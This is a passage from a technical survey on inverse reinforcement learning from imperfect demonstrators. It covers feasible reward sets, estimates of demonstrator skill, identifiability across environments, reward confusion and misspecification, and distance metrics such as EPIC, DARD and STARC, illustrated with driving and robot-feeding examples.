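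The observer can do better if the learner always chooses actions with probability proportional to $e^{\beta\hat R(a)}$, where $\hat R$ is the learner's current estimate of the reward and gradually approaches the truth. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then estimate the reward of action $a$ as $\frac{1}{\beta}\log p(a)$ plus a constant, where $p(a)$ is the share of all choices so far that were $a$. Early mistakes still count towards $p(a)$, but their share shrinks over time. If the learner's total error grows no faster than the square root of time, the observer's average error falls roughly as one over the square root of time. The bound on this error is also inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest action, so it is uninformative about actions that the learner hardly ever tries. In tasks with several states, the same procedure recovers the values of actions, not their immediate rewards.

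Counting does not use the order in which the learner improved. Like the maximum-entropy method, it would assign reward to any bad habit that the learner ends up with.

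## Can the reward be pinned down when no demonstrator is optimal?

Most of the methods so far return a single reward, which usually reflects any bad habit that all the demonstrators share. A more cautious approach starts with every reward that fits what we know about the demonstrators and removes those that each new demonstrator rules out. The remaining rewards form the feasible reward set. If an expert is optimal, these are the rewards that satisfy Ng and Russell's inequalities, but for a driver who is decent but not optimal, we also have to specify how good the driver is.

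The suboptimality gap provides the scale. If $d$ is a driver's occupancy measure, the gap under a reward $r$ is

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(r,d)=\max_{d'}\sum_{s,a}d'(s,a)\,r(s,a)-\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,r(s,a),$$

where $d'$ ranges over the occupancy measures of all possible policies. Declaring that a driver's gap is at most $\varepsilon$ then rules out every reward under which the driver would be worse than that. Kim and colleagues also require rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1 over all state-action pairs, because otherwise any reward could meet any bound by shrinking.

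### Two half-good drivers

Suppose drivers split their time equally between motorways and car parks. On the motorway, a driver either keeps a safe distance or tailgates. In a car park, a driver either parks carefully or scrapes other cars. One demonstrator, the scraper, always keeps a safe distance on the motorway but always scrapes other cars when parking. The other, the tailgater, always parks carefully but always tailgates on the motorway. An instructor states that each demonstrator has a gap of at most 0.25.

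Let $x$ be the reward for keeping a distance minus the reward for tailgating, and $y$ the reward for careful parking minus the reward for scraping. The scraper loses return if $y$ is positive or $x$ is negative, and the tailgater loses return in the opposite cases. Each situation takes up half the time, so the two bounds are

$$\max(0,y)+\max(0,-x)\le 0.5,\qquad \max(0,x)+\max(0,-y)\le 0.5.$$

Because the rewards add up to 1, every possible reward lies in a diamond whose corners are at 1 and −1 on the horizontal $x$ axis and the vertical $y$ axis. The scraper's bound cuts off the top and left corners, which leaves 69% of the diamond. The tailgater's bound cuts off the right and bottom corners. The rewards that satisfy both bounds form a hexagon with 38% of the diamond's area.

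The sensible reward, $x=y=0.5$, is the hexagon's top right corner. The opposite corner, $x=y=-0.5$, which rewards tailgating and scraping, is also in the set. Each driver does one of the two things that this reversed reward favours, so neither looks worse under it than under the sensible one. The flat reward, under which all behaviour is equally good, is in the middle. The bounds only limit how bad the two drivers can be, so they don't determine which half of each driver's behaviour was good.

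### Weaker experts alongside an optimal one

A third driver known to be optimal would settle the direction by ruling out every reward with a negative $x$ or $y$. *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) analyses this combination of one optimal expert and several weaker ones, and requires each weaker expert's bound to hold from every starting state.

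Weaker experts provide information about actions that the optimal expert never takes. If a weaker driver always tailgates and is still nearly as good as the optimal driver, tailgating can't be very bad. In Poiani and colleagues' smallest example, the optimal expert takes one action and the weaker expert takes another, and each action has a reward between 0 and 1. The possible pairs of rewards form a square, and half of it remains once the optimal expert's action must have a reward at least as high as the other's. Adding the assumption that the weaker expert's reward is at most 0.5 lower removes a quarter of what is left.

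The more often a weaker expert takes an action, the more tightly its behaviour limits how bad that action can be. If the weaker expert's gap is at most $\xi$, an action that the optimal expert avoids can be worse than the best one by at most $\xi$ divided by the product of the weaker expert's probability of taking the action and its expected discounted number of visits to the state. With $\xi=0.5$ and one expected visit, tailgating can be worse than the best action by at most 0.5 if the driver always tailgates, but by up to 5 if the driver tailgates one time in ten. A weaker expert who behaves exactly like the optimal one adds no information about the reward.

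For dangerous behaviour, we would rather know that it is at least a certain amount worse, and the theory also works with such lower bounds. In the same two-action example, declaring a gap of at least 0.5 would remove three quarters of the remaining rewards instead of one quarter. The careless drivers' recordings would be useful in this way, since we know those drivers are much worse than the careful ones.

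Sometimes one can calculate an upper bound without knowing the reward. Poiani and colleagues give formulas for a weaker expert who has the same goal but a different discount factor, who learned in a slightly different environment, or whose policy is close to the optimal one. These bounds can be very loose. For discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, the formula gives 10, which is the highest possible return. For 0.9 and 0.89, it gives about 1.8. In the worst case, estimating the smaller set also takes at least as much data as estimating the set for the optimal expert alone, and it can take much more if the weaker experts rarely take some of their actions.

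### One constraint for each demonstrator

Kim and colleagues drop the optimal expert. They keep a reward $r$ if there are state values $v$ that satisfy

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[v(s_0)]-\sum_{s,a}d_k(s,a)\,r(s,a)\le\varepsilon_k\quad\text{for every demonstrator }k,$$

$$v(s)\ge r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')\,|\,s,a]\quad\text{for every state and action}.$$

The second condition ensures that $v$ is at least the value of any policy. The first term of the first condition is therefore at least the best possible return, so the condition keeps each demonstrator's return within $\varepsilon_k$ of the best possible. The conditions are linear in $r$ and $v$, so a linear programme can search the whole set, and each new demonstrator adds only one inequality.

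Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set, and it never removes the true reward as long as the declared bound is correct. The set shrinks exactly when the new bound is smaller than the demonstrator's gap under at least one of the remaining rewards. A simpler condition, sufficient but not necessary, is $\varepsilon<\alpha/N$, where $\alpha$ is the share of time the new demonstrator spends on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited, and $N$ is the number of pairs already visited. This condition works because all the earlier demonstrators are optimal under a reward of $1/N$ on each already visited pair and zero elsewhere, while the new one falls short by $\alpha/N$. When the tailgater joins the scraper, $\alpha=1$ and $N=2$, so a bound of 0.25 is small enough to shrink the set.

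How close does the remaining set come to the rewards that make the truly optimal driver optimal? Kim and colleagues measure this by the largest gap that the optimal driver has under any remaining reward, and prove two limits on it. One applies when the demonstrators come close to optimal behaviour. If $d$ is a weighted average of their occupancy measures, $\varepsilon$ is the same average of their bounds and $d^*$ is the optimal driver's occupancy measure, the largest gap is at most

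$$\sum_{s,a}|d(s,a)-d^*(s,a)|+\varepsilon.$$

Under any remaining reward, the averaged behaviour is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so switching from $d$ to $d^*$ can change the return by at most the sum of the differences between them.

Their other theorem needs no near-optimal demonstrator. In essence, it requires that for every reward under which the optimal driver falls short by more than $\delta$, some demonstrator $k$ earns less than the optimal driver by more than $\varepsilon_k-\delta$. That demonstrator's own gap is then more than $\delta+(\varepsilon_k-\delta)=\varepsilon_k$, which breaks the declared bound and rules out the reward. If every such reward is ruled out this way, the optimal driver's gap is at most $\delta$ under any reward that remains. A finite number of demonstrators can be enough.

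Kim and colleagues call this condition sufficient coverage, but it requires more than demonstrating every correct action. The scraper and the tailgater show both correct actions between them, yet the reversed reward is still not ruled out. Under that reward, a driver who does everything right has a gap of 0.5.

The guarantee also can't be exact unless some demonstrator has a bound of zero. The flat reward gives everyone a gap of zero, so it always stays in the set. Adding a very small amount of a wrong reward to it produces very small gaps, which also satisfy the bounds. So a small gap for the optimal driver under the learned reward doesn't guarantee that an agent trained on that reward will drive well. For example, $x=y=-0.01$ is in the hexagon and gives the optimal driver a gap of only 0.01, but an agent trained on it would tailgate and scrape all the time, because the signs of $x$ and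 $y$ determine the best behaviour.

### How pooled estimates go wrong

One clear advantage of the constraints is that useless demonstrators do no harm. Suppose one driver brakes at amber lights 99% of the time and ten others always drive on. If braking is correct, the good driver's gap is at most 0.01 and the others' gaps are at most 1. The bound of 0.01 means driving on can be better than braking by at most about 0.01. A bound of 1 rules out nothing, so the ten bad drivers have no effect.

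The maximum-entropy method pools the choices of all eleven drivers, so driving on makes up 91% of them, and the best-fitting reward favours it by the largest amount the normalisation allows. Kim and colleagues prove that fixing a different temperature for each level of quality doesn't solve this, because enough bad drivers will outweigh the good one however little weight each gets.

Their example for ranking methods such as T-REX has three roads. The best driver takes road 1, two middling drivers almost always take road 2, and a poor driver takes road 3. The ranking includes only three comparisons, in which each of the first three drivers beats the poor one. Since road 2 explains two of these comparisons and road 1 explains one, the method puts all the reward on road 2 and none on road 1. If the ranking also included comparisons in which the best driver beats both middling ones, the same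 method would avoid this failure and put all the reward on road 1.

Both examples include a demonstrator who is optimal or nearly optimal and has a tight bound. They show the benefit of knowing which demonstrators are good, but not whether a reward can be recovered when none are.

### The final choice is a contrast

Training an agent takes one reward, not a set. To choose it, Kim and colleagues bring in a baseline policy that they know or assume to be much worse than the demonstrators, and pick the feasible reward that maximises

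$$\sum_{s,a}r(s,a)\,\big(\bar d(s,a)-d_{\text{base}}(s,a)\big),$$

where $\bar d$ is the demonstrators' average occupancy measure and $d_{\text{base}}$ the baseline's. This is again a comparison of better with worse behaviour, based on the difference between two occupancy measures where earlier methods used the logarithm of their ratio.

In the driving example, suppose the baseline driver both tailgates and scrapes. The quantity to maximise is then $(x+y)/4$, which is highest within the hexagon at the sensible corner, $x=y=0.5$. The baseline determines the direction in which to maximise, which the bounds alone could not do. The bounds are still needed, because without them a reward for keeping a distance and nothing for careful parking would score just as well.

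When no natural baseline is available, Kim and colleagues suggest one that acts at random. That wouldn't help here, because the scraper and the tailgater average out to the same behaviour as random choices, so every reward would give their average and the baseline the same score. An alternative is to declare that one demonstrator outperforms another by at least a certain margin, which adds another linear constraint and rules out the flat reward.

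### Portals and tools

The portal grid tests the method without a near-optimal demonstrator, because each demonstrator knows only one portal. Kim and colleagues also tried a version in which each new demonstrator knows one more portal than the last, making the twentieth optimal. The table shows the optimal policy's average gap under the learned reward, over 20 random maps.

| Demonstrators | Method | Gap with 1 | Gap with 20 |
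|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| Each knows one more than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |

Twenty specialists were therefore almost as useful as a series that ended with a perfect demonstrator. It is less clear that the shrinking set explains this. Every demonstrator had a declared bound of 0.1, and the grid has 2,000 state-action pairs. No gap can exceed the largest single reward, so any reward function that never exceeds 0.1 satisfies all the bounds. The bounds matter only once the contrast with the baseline has concentrated a lot of reward on a few pairs. The maximum-entropy method had no baseline to compare with, and the experiment does not separate the effects of the bounds and the contrast.

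For the tool-calling test, Kim and colleagues used a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the exact linear programme with a loss that rewards the contrast and penalises constraint violations, and trained the model to output advantages directly. The learned score ranked the correct response above one with a single wrong tool name 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with five. Its average accuracy was 70.2%, compared with 32.3% for maximum entropy.

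In this test, a demonstrator who didn't know a tool wrote "unknown" in its place. The baseline responses contained "unknown" for every tool, so the demonstrators' mistakes cancelled exactly in the contrast and only their correct calls remained. Real demonstrators' mistakes are unlikely to match a baseline so closely. An ordinary classifier trained to separate the demonstrations from the baseline might also have done well, and would have been an informative comparison.

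Applying the method to recordings alone adds another uncertainty. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, point out that whether a reward belongs in the set depends on where untried actions lead, which no amount of recorded data can show. They therefore estimate two sets even for an optimal expert, one inside the true set and one containing it. Kim and colleagues' loss checks the condition on state values only for recorded steps, so it doesn't test where untried actions would lead.

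### Declaring skill or estimating it

The method replaces the assumption of an optimal demonstrator with a number for each demonstrator, and a wrong number can produce a wrong reward without any warning. If the instructor mistakenly declares the scraper perfect, $y$ can no longer be positive, and the method selects $x=0.5$ and $y=0$, which ignores parking altogether. The flat reward satisfies all the constraints, so the instructor can't detect the mistake by checking for an empty set. Kim and colleagues suggest gradually tightening loose bounds, but this requires some other way to check performance.

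*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) estimates each demonstrator's skill from the recordings instead. The method, IRLEED, assumes that demonstrator $i$ follows the maximum-entropy rule under a distorted reward $r+b_i$, with precision $\beta_i$. The distortion $b_i$ represents mistaken goals, and a low precision represents haphazard choices. IRLEED fits the shared reward $r$ and every demonstrator's $b_i$ and $\beta_i$ together, and demonstrators with higher precision have more influence on $r$.

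However, the recordings depend only on the sum $r+b_i$ and the precision, so a shared reward of zero would fit perfectly if each demonstrator's distortion accounted for their whole reward. To prevent this, Beliaev and Pedarsani penalise large distortions. If the precisions are fixed and the penalty is the sum of squares, the best shared reward is the average of the demonstrators' individual rewards. For example, if three drivers value keeping a distance over tailgating at 2, 1.5 and −0.5, the shared value is 1. Averaging cancels distortions that differ at random, but not those the demonstrators have in common. On the portal grid, the averaged reward would presumably not favour using the portals, because nearly all the demonstrators ignore them.

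The simulated tests suited this assumption because the researchers drew each demonstrator's distortion independently at random. On a small grid, IRLEED's policies performed 30.3% better on average than those of the maximum-entropy method. In Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, the demonstrators were both imprecise and biased, and IRLEED earned 1.28 times the best demonstrator's return. The same underlying algorithm without the skill estimates earned 0.68 times as much. IRLEED had no advantage when the demonstrations were clean. Beliaev and Pedarsani examined the recovered reward itself only on the grid and give no guarantee that it is the true reward.

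### Experts in different environments

Observing experts in different circumstances can also narrow down the reward. At the fork, the slip road gives 0 and then 2 for the motorway, while the town street gives 1. One good driver's choices show only that the slip road route is better by 1 in total. A second driver has the same rewards but counts the next step's reward at half its value, and so chooses evenly between the two routes. Halving the motorway's reward removed an advantage of 1, so the motorway must be worth 2, and the street must give 1 more than the slip road itself. If the motorway closes, a car trained on this reward will correctly take the street.

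*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano et al., 2022) gives a general test for whether two experts' behaviour determines their shared reward up to a constant. A single maximum-entropy expert's behaviour is consistent with any list of state values, and each list implies a reward. Two experts with the same reward each have their own list, and both lists must imply that reward for every state and action. This requirement gives a system of linear equations. With $|S|$ states, the reward is determined up to a constant exactly when the system's matrix has rank $2|S|-1$. The matrix depends only on the transitions and discount factors, so its rank can be checked before collecting any demonstrations. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states, the rank was always the required 35.

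The test always fails when some part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of what the expert does. No number of experts can reveal whether a driver likes rain, because drivers can't affect the weather. This ambiguity doesn't matter for choosing actions. Rolland and colleagues tested a grid where wind pushes the agent around. The reward remained ambiguous, but once they had observed four experts under different wind patterns, any reward consistent with all four led to optimal behaviour under new patterns.

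These experts must be optimal apart from the random variation that the maximum-entropy model allows, and any systematic mistake they make would end up in the inferred reward. Declared bounds could in principle relax this requirement, because a limit on a driver's gap in a second environment is also a linear constraint on the same reward. However, Kim and colleagues develop and test their theory in only one environment at a time.

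## When is the recovered reward wrong, and how can one tell?

Methods based on the log ratio also make assumptions, but unlike a declared bound on a driver's skill, most of them are unstated. A reward can fit every recording even when one of these assumptions is false.

### Roads that only one group uses

Suppose 5 of 100 careful drivers take a coast road and none of 100 careless drivers do. The ratio is 5 to 0, so the log ratio is infinite. The usual fix is to add a small number to every count. Adding 1 gives the coast road a reward of $\log 6\approx 1.79$, while adding 0.01 gives $\log 501\approx 6.22$, so the reward depends mostly on a number the analyst picked.

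We can't tell from the data which is right. If 3% of all careless drivers used the coast road, a sample of 100 careless drivers would still include none who used it about one time in twenty, and the correct log ratio would be only $\log(5/3)\approx 0.51$. For a road that neither group uses, the ratio is 0 to 0, but a neural network will still give it a reward based on similar roads.

If the two groups share no roads at all, a classifier can sort every recording by road without learning anything about driving.

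### When good driving happens to be in daylight

Even with plenty of overlap, the two groups may differ in ways that have nothing to do with quality. Suppose 90% of the careful trips took place in daylight but only 30% of the careless ones, because of when each company recorded them. Careful drivers kept a safe distance on 80% of trips and careless drivers on 40%, regardless of the time of day. The log ratio of a daytime trip with tailgating is $\log(0.9/0.3)+\log(0.2/0.6)=0$. For a night trip at a safe distance, it is $\log(0.1/0.7)+\log(0.8/0.4)\approx -1.25$. The recovered reward therefore ranks tailgating by day above driving safely at night, and more recordings from the same companies would not correct this.

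*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of error "reward confusion" and compares it to a known problem in the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right, so agents can learn to run right instead of getting the coin.

### Accurate rewards that train bad behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested how much damage such errors do. For each of three simulated robot tasks, they replaced between 0% and 100% of an expert agent's actions with random ones. This produced 324 trajectories of varying quality, or 52,326 pairs. They used the true reward to label the better trajectory in each pair, so the labels contained no mistakes. Then they fitted a reward to these labels with the Bradley-Terry model and trained new agents on that reward.

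| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new pairs | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target with an arm | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching a patient's itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards worked well for judging recordings but poorly for training agents. The fault lay in the rewards, not the training, because each reward gave its own failing agent a higher score than the successful agent. In the reaching task, the failing agent scored 45.0 and the successful one 3.4.

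In the feeding task, the robot moved the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head. Let $x$ be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimetres, negative if the spoon is behind it, and suppose for simplicity that the true reward is $-|x|$ and the learned reward is $-x$. In nearly all the recordings, the spoon approached from the front, where $x$ is positive and the two rewards are equal. But when the spoon is 10 centimetres behind the mouth, the true reward is −10 and the learned one is +10. In the reaching task, fast arm movements had been slightly more common in states with high reward, so the agent folded its arm and spun it as fast as it could.

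Removing irrelevant inputs, such as the arm's joint angles and speeds, helped the reaching agent a great deal. It didn't help the feeding agent, because its reward depended in the wrong way on a relevant input, the distance to the mouth. Removing a relevant input can do harm. When the food's location was removed from the reward's inputs, success at feeding fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, and the robot brought an empty spoon to the mouth. An agent that also lacked the food's location but was trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time.

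Tien and colleagues also simulated a judge whose errors followed the Bradley-Terry formula and who got fewer than 3% of pairs wrong. These errors made the trained agents much worse, although the learned reward's accuracy on new pairs stayed as high as before. In theory such errors are useful, because their frequency shows how far apart two returns are.

### Small errors under a long search

High accuracy gives little protection because training an agent is a search for high reward, and the search also finds the reward's mistakes. Suppose a learned reward is correct except for one trip in 1,000, which it rates as excellent although the trip ends in a crash. It ranks random pairs of trips correctly at least 99.8% of the time. If we use it to pick the best of 10 random trips, the chance of picking a crash is about 1%, but with 1,000 trips the chance is about 63%. Tien and colleagues trained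 their agents for a million steps. Reinforcement learning also returns to behaviour that scored well before, which random sampling does not do.

Scaling up a log ratio to outdo the good demonstrators is risky for the same reason, since it also scales up the errors.

### Skill that looks like preference

Suppose experienced drivers have no preference between a tight space on the street and a place in a car park, and use each half the time. Beginners have no preference either, but few can get into a tight space, so 95% end up in the car park. The log ratio favours the street by $\log(0.5/0.05)-\log(0.5/0.95)=\log 19\approx 2.94$, although nobody prefers it. Doubling this reward would send 95% of drivers to the tight spaces. Anything weak agents can't manage will look valuable, whether or not the strong agents care about it.

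The problem remains when learning from one group at a time. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a standard model in which a demonstrator chooses actions with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$, where $Q^*$ is the value of an action followed by optimal behaviour. They proved that a learner using this model infers a reward with the right optimal policies exactly when the real demonstrator takes the best actions most often, however they choose them. A beginner who parks in the car park 95% of the time, when the street would be better for them, violates this condition. They also found that a learner that assumes perfectly optimal demonstrators tolerates no deviation from that assumption.

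### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal a goal

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that no method can work out the demonstrators' limitations from their behaviour and correct for them without further assumptions. The paper describes a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, the rule that turns any reward into behaviour, including all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi=p(R)$. For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The careless drivers at the amber light, for example, may want to drive on and be fairly good at getting what they want, or they may want to brake and be bad at it.

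In their poker example, only one unlikely hand could beat Alice's, but her opponent Bob is playing confidently. She stays in. She may want to win money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. These two rewards are exact opposites, yet both explain why she stays in.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. But some of the simplest explanations are absurd:

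- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward.
- The person always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever they do and 0 for everything else.
- The person always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever they do and 0 for everything else.

Some wrong explanations of a person's behaviour take only a few more lines of code than a description of the behaviour itself, which every explanation has to reproduce. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally, without proving it, that a realistic account of human biases would be longer because it has to specify how strong each bias is. They show that reversing both the reward and the planner gives an explanation of about the same length as the original, so we can't use simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite. Observing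 the person in more situations might not help either.

### How much do quality labels add?

A quality label gives information about the goal that the behaviour doesn't contain, so it is an example of what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. Suppose we know that careful drivers have a higher return than careless ones under the true reward. This rules out the zero reward, the exact opposite of the true reward, and the reward of −1 for whatever careful drivers do, which puts them last. The objection that a goal and its reverse are indistinguishable therefore no longer applies.

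However, a reward function that gives 1 to whatever careful drivers do easily passes this test, even though it treats their bad habits as perfect. Labelling drivers as careful also doesn't show whether they do better because of their goals, their skill or less noise in their actions. Comparing individual trips would narrow down the possible rewards further.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) uses stronger information, namely behaviour on many tasks whose rewards are known. It trains a network on this data to predict the reward of any state from a few trajectories. The network needs no theory of human error. If beginners in the training data often miss tight spaces they wanted, it can learn not to treat a miss as evidence that a beginner didn't want the space. On simulated robot tasks, the method inferred rewards from very poor demonstrations about as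 accurately as those demonstrations allowed. However, someone has to supply the known rewards, and new demonstrators must behave like those in the training data. The method answers the impossibility argument by assuming that people's mistakes carry over from tasks with known goals to tasks with unknown ones.

### Slightly wrong assumptions about the demonstrator

Without such data, a learner has to assume a model of behaviour, and the model will be somewhat wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) asked whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the reward. This holds for the demonstrator's temperature, because a wrong value only rescales the reward. But they proved that even an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can leave the learned reward at a distance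 of at least 0.5 from the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Shaping explains why. If the potential is 1,000 in car parks and 0 elsewhere, shaping with a discount factor of 0.99 adds 990 for entering a car park and −1,000 for leaving it one step later. A driver who discounts by 0.99 gains $990-0.99\times 1{,}000=0$ from a detour through a car park, so a learner that assumes 0.99 can't distinguish the shaped reward from the original. A driver who discounts by 0.98 gains $990-980=10$ from every such detour, so the two rewards lead this driver to behave quite differently.

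A tiny change in the observed behaviour can provably correspond to a large change in the reward. A driver who brakes at 50.1% of amber lights appears to prefer braking, while one who brakes at 49.9% appears to prefer driving on. Telling the two drivers apart reliably would take about a million observations.

These are worst cases. When the error in the discount factor is small, the misleading reward needs a very large potential, so a method that favours small rewards would rarely choose it. Skalse and Abate say that restricting the set of allowed rewards might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the set still contains the true reward. The result about transitions also matters for methods that combine several experts. Rolland and colleagues warn that their rank test can be misleading when the transition probabilities are only estimates.

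### What each test can miss

The reward $-x$ from the feeding example is a useful case for comparing the tests that researchers apply to recovered rewards.

| Test | Result for the reward $-x$ |
|---|---|
| Telling good recordings from bad | Passes, since nearly all recordings approach from the front |
| Locating a known goal | Passes on the recorded positions, where the mouth has the highest reward |
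| Steering a new model | Probably passes if the model has also seen only approaches from the front |
| Retraining an agent | Fails, because the spoon ends up behind the head |
| Distance to the true reward | 0 or 0.71, depending on the positions used |

Telling good recordings from bad is the weakest test of a contrast method because it repeats the training task. Recordings from the same source share the same confounds, and in Razin and colleagues' work, a change of wording alone could undo an implicit reward's perfect accuracy. Checking whether the reward is highest at the goal requires already knowing the goal, and it tests only the reward's peak. Nuti and colleagues' maze version of this test was fairly good because the base trips covered the whole maze. Using the reward to steer a model rarely tests it where it is badly wrong, because the output stays close to what the model would do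 anyway.

Retraining does reach them, but it takes a lot of computing and may be dangerous outside a simulator. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, add that it doesn't distinguish a bad reward from a failure to optimize it. Tien and colleagues' check, which looks at which agent the learned reward scores higher, can separate the two. On the running robot HalfCheetah, an agent trained on a reward learned from their largest dataset succeeded only 33% of the time, compared with 86% for one trained on the true reward. But the learned reward scored the better agent at 816 and its own agent at 191, so the training had failed and the reward was roughly right.

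### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Comparing two rewards directly avoids training an agent. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, since a reward and 100 times that reward are far apart but favour the same behaviour, while 0.001 and −0.001 times a reward are close together but favour opposite behaviour. The EPIC distance, introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), first replaces each reward by

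$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are states and actions drawn independently from a chosen distribution. If we add shaping to $R$, all the potentials cancel in this expression. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards, which removes differences in scale and offset, and the distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. It is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

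When the reward depends only on the next state, the adjustment only subtracts a constant, as *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out, so $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation. For the spoon, $-x$ and $-|x|$ have a correlation of 1 on positions in front of the mouth, which gives a distance of 0. On positions spread evenly on both sides of the mouth, the correlation is 0 and the distance is 0.71.

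Tien and colleagues found such reversals in practice. On the data used for learning the reward, a larger network's reward was closer to the true reward than a smaller network's (a distance of 0.210 against 0.233). On the states agents visited while training on these rewards, the larger network's reward was further away (0.707 against 0.598). A distance is therefore most informative when measured on the states an agent will reach when it optimizes the reward, but finding those states requires training the agent.

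EPIC also computes rewards for impossible events, because it draws the next state independently of the current one. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A learned reward wasn't trained on anything like this, so the values it gives are arbitrary. Their alternative, DARD, draws next states from a model of the environment, which keeps nearly all the events realistic. In two simulated environments, it predicted the performance of trained agents much better than EPIC did. DARD needs a good model of the environment, and it suits cases where the environment won't change much.

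A small distance between two rewards should also mean that using one in place of the other causes little loss. The EPIC paper proves a bound on the loss from following a policy that is optimal for the wrong reward. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object in *STARC* that trained agents are often not optimal, and show that neither EPIC nor DARD bounds the worst-case loss across all policies. The STARC distances give both upper and lower bounds on this loss, and they also adjust for rewards shifted between possible next states.

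All these distances need the true reward, so one can use them to evaluate a method in a simulator but not a reward recovered from real drivers. One could still compare two recovered rewards, say one from daytime trips and one from night trips. A large distance would show that at least one is wrong, but the distance would be small if both had the same confound.

### Matched data, varied failures and a shorter search

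Matching the good and bad data removes known confounds. In the daylight example, giving each group the same share of night trips brings the log ratio for daylight to zero and leaves the preference for keeping a distance unchanged. Uchibe's Atari experiments matched the data thoroughly by starting the human and random actions from the same states. In the parking example, we would compare only trips where the street spaces were wide enough for a beginner. But matching the groups on how often they brake hard would go too far, because it would remove part of what distinguishes careful drivers.

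More varied bad examples help where the recordings have gaps. For example, a single correct comparison between a spoon at the mouth and a spoon behind the head contradicts the reward $-x$. But it is hard to know in advance which failures to record. One option is to let the agent find them and then label what it did, but the evidence for this is mixed. In a preliminary test, Tien and colleagues repeated this for 50 rounds, adding comparisons with 10 new trajectories each time, and the agents still performed poorly. Wiliński and colleagues had more success with language models, where refitting the reward to the model's recent answers stopped the answers from growing ever longer.

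The remaining option is to limit the optimization. Tien and colleagues subtracted a penalty for behaviour unlike the recordings, as measured by a classifier. The penalty didn't help at any strength they tried, and performance got even worse. They suspect that the agent exploited errors in the classifier, which they had trained beforehand and left unchanged. A stricter limit is to let the learner only reweight recorded actions, as ContraDICE does, or to pick the best of ten outputs instead of the best of thousands. A policy that copies recorded spoon movements is unlikely to move the spoon behind the patient's head, but it also can't find a better way to feed someone than those in the recordings.
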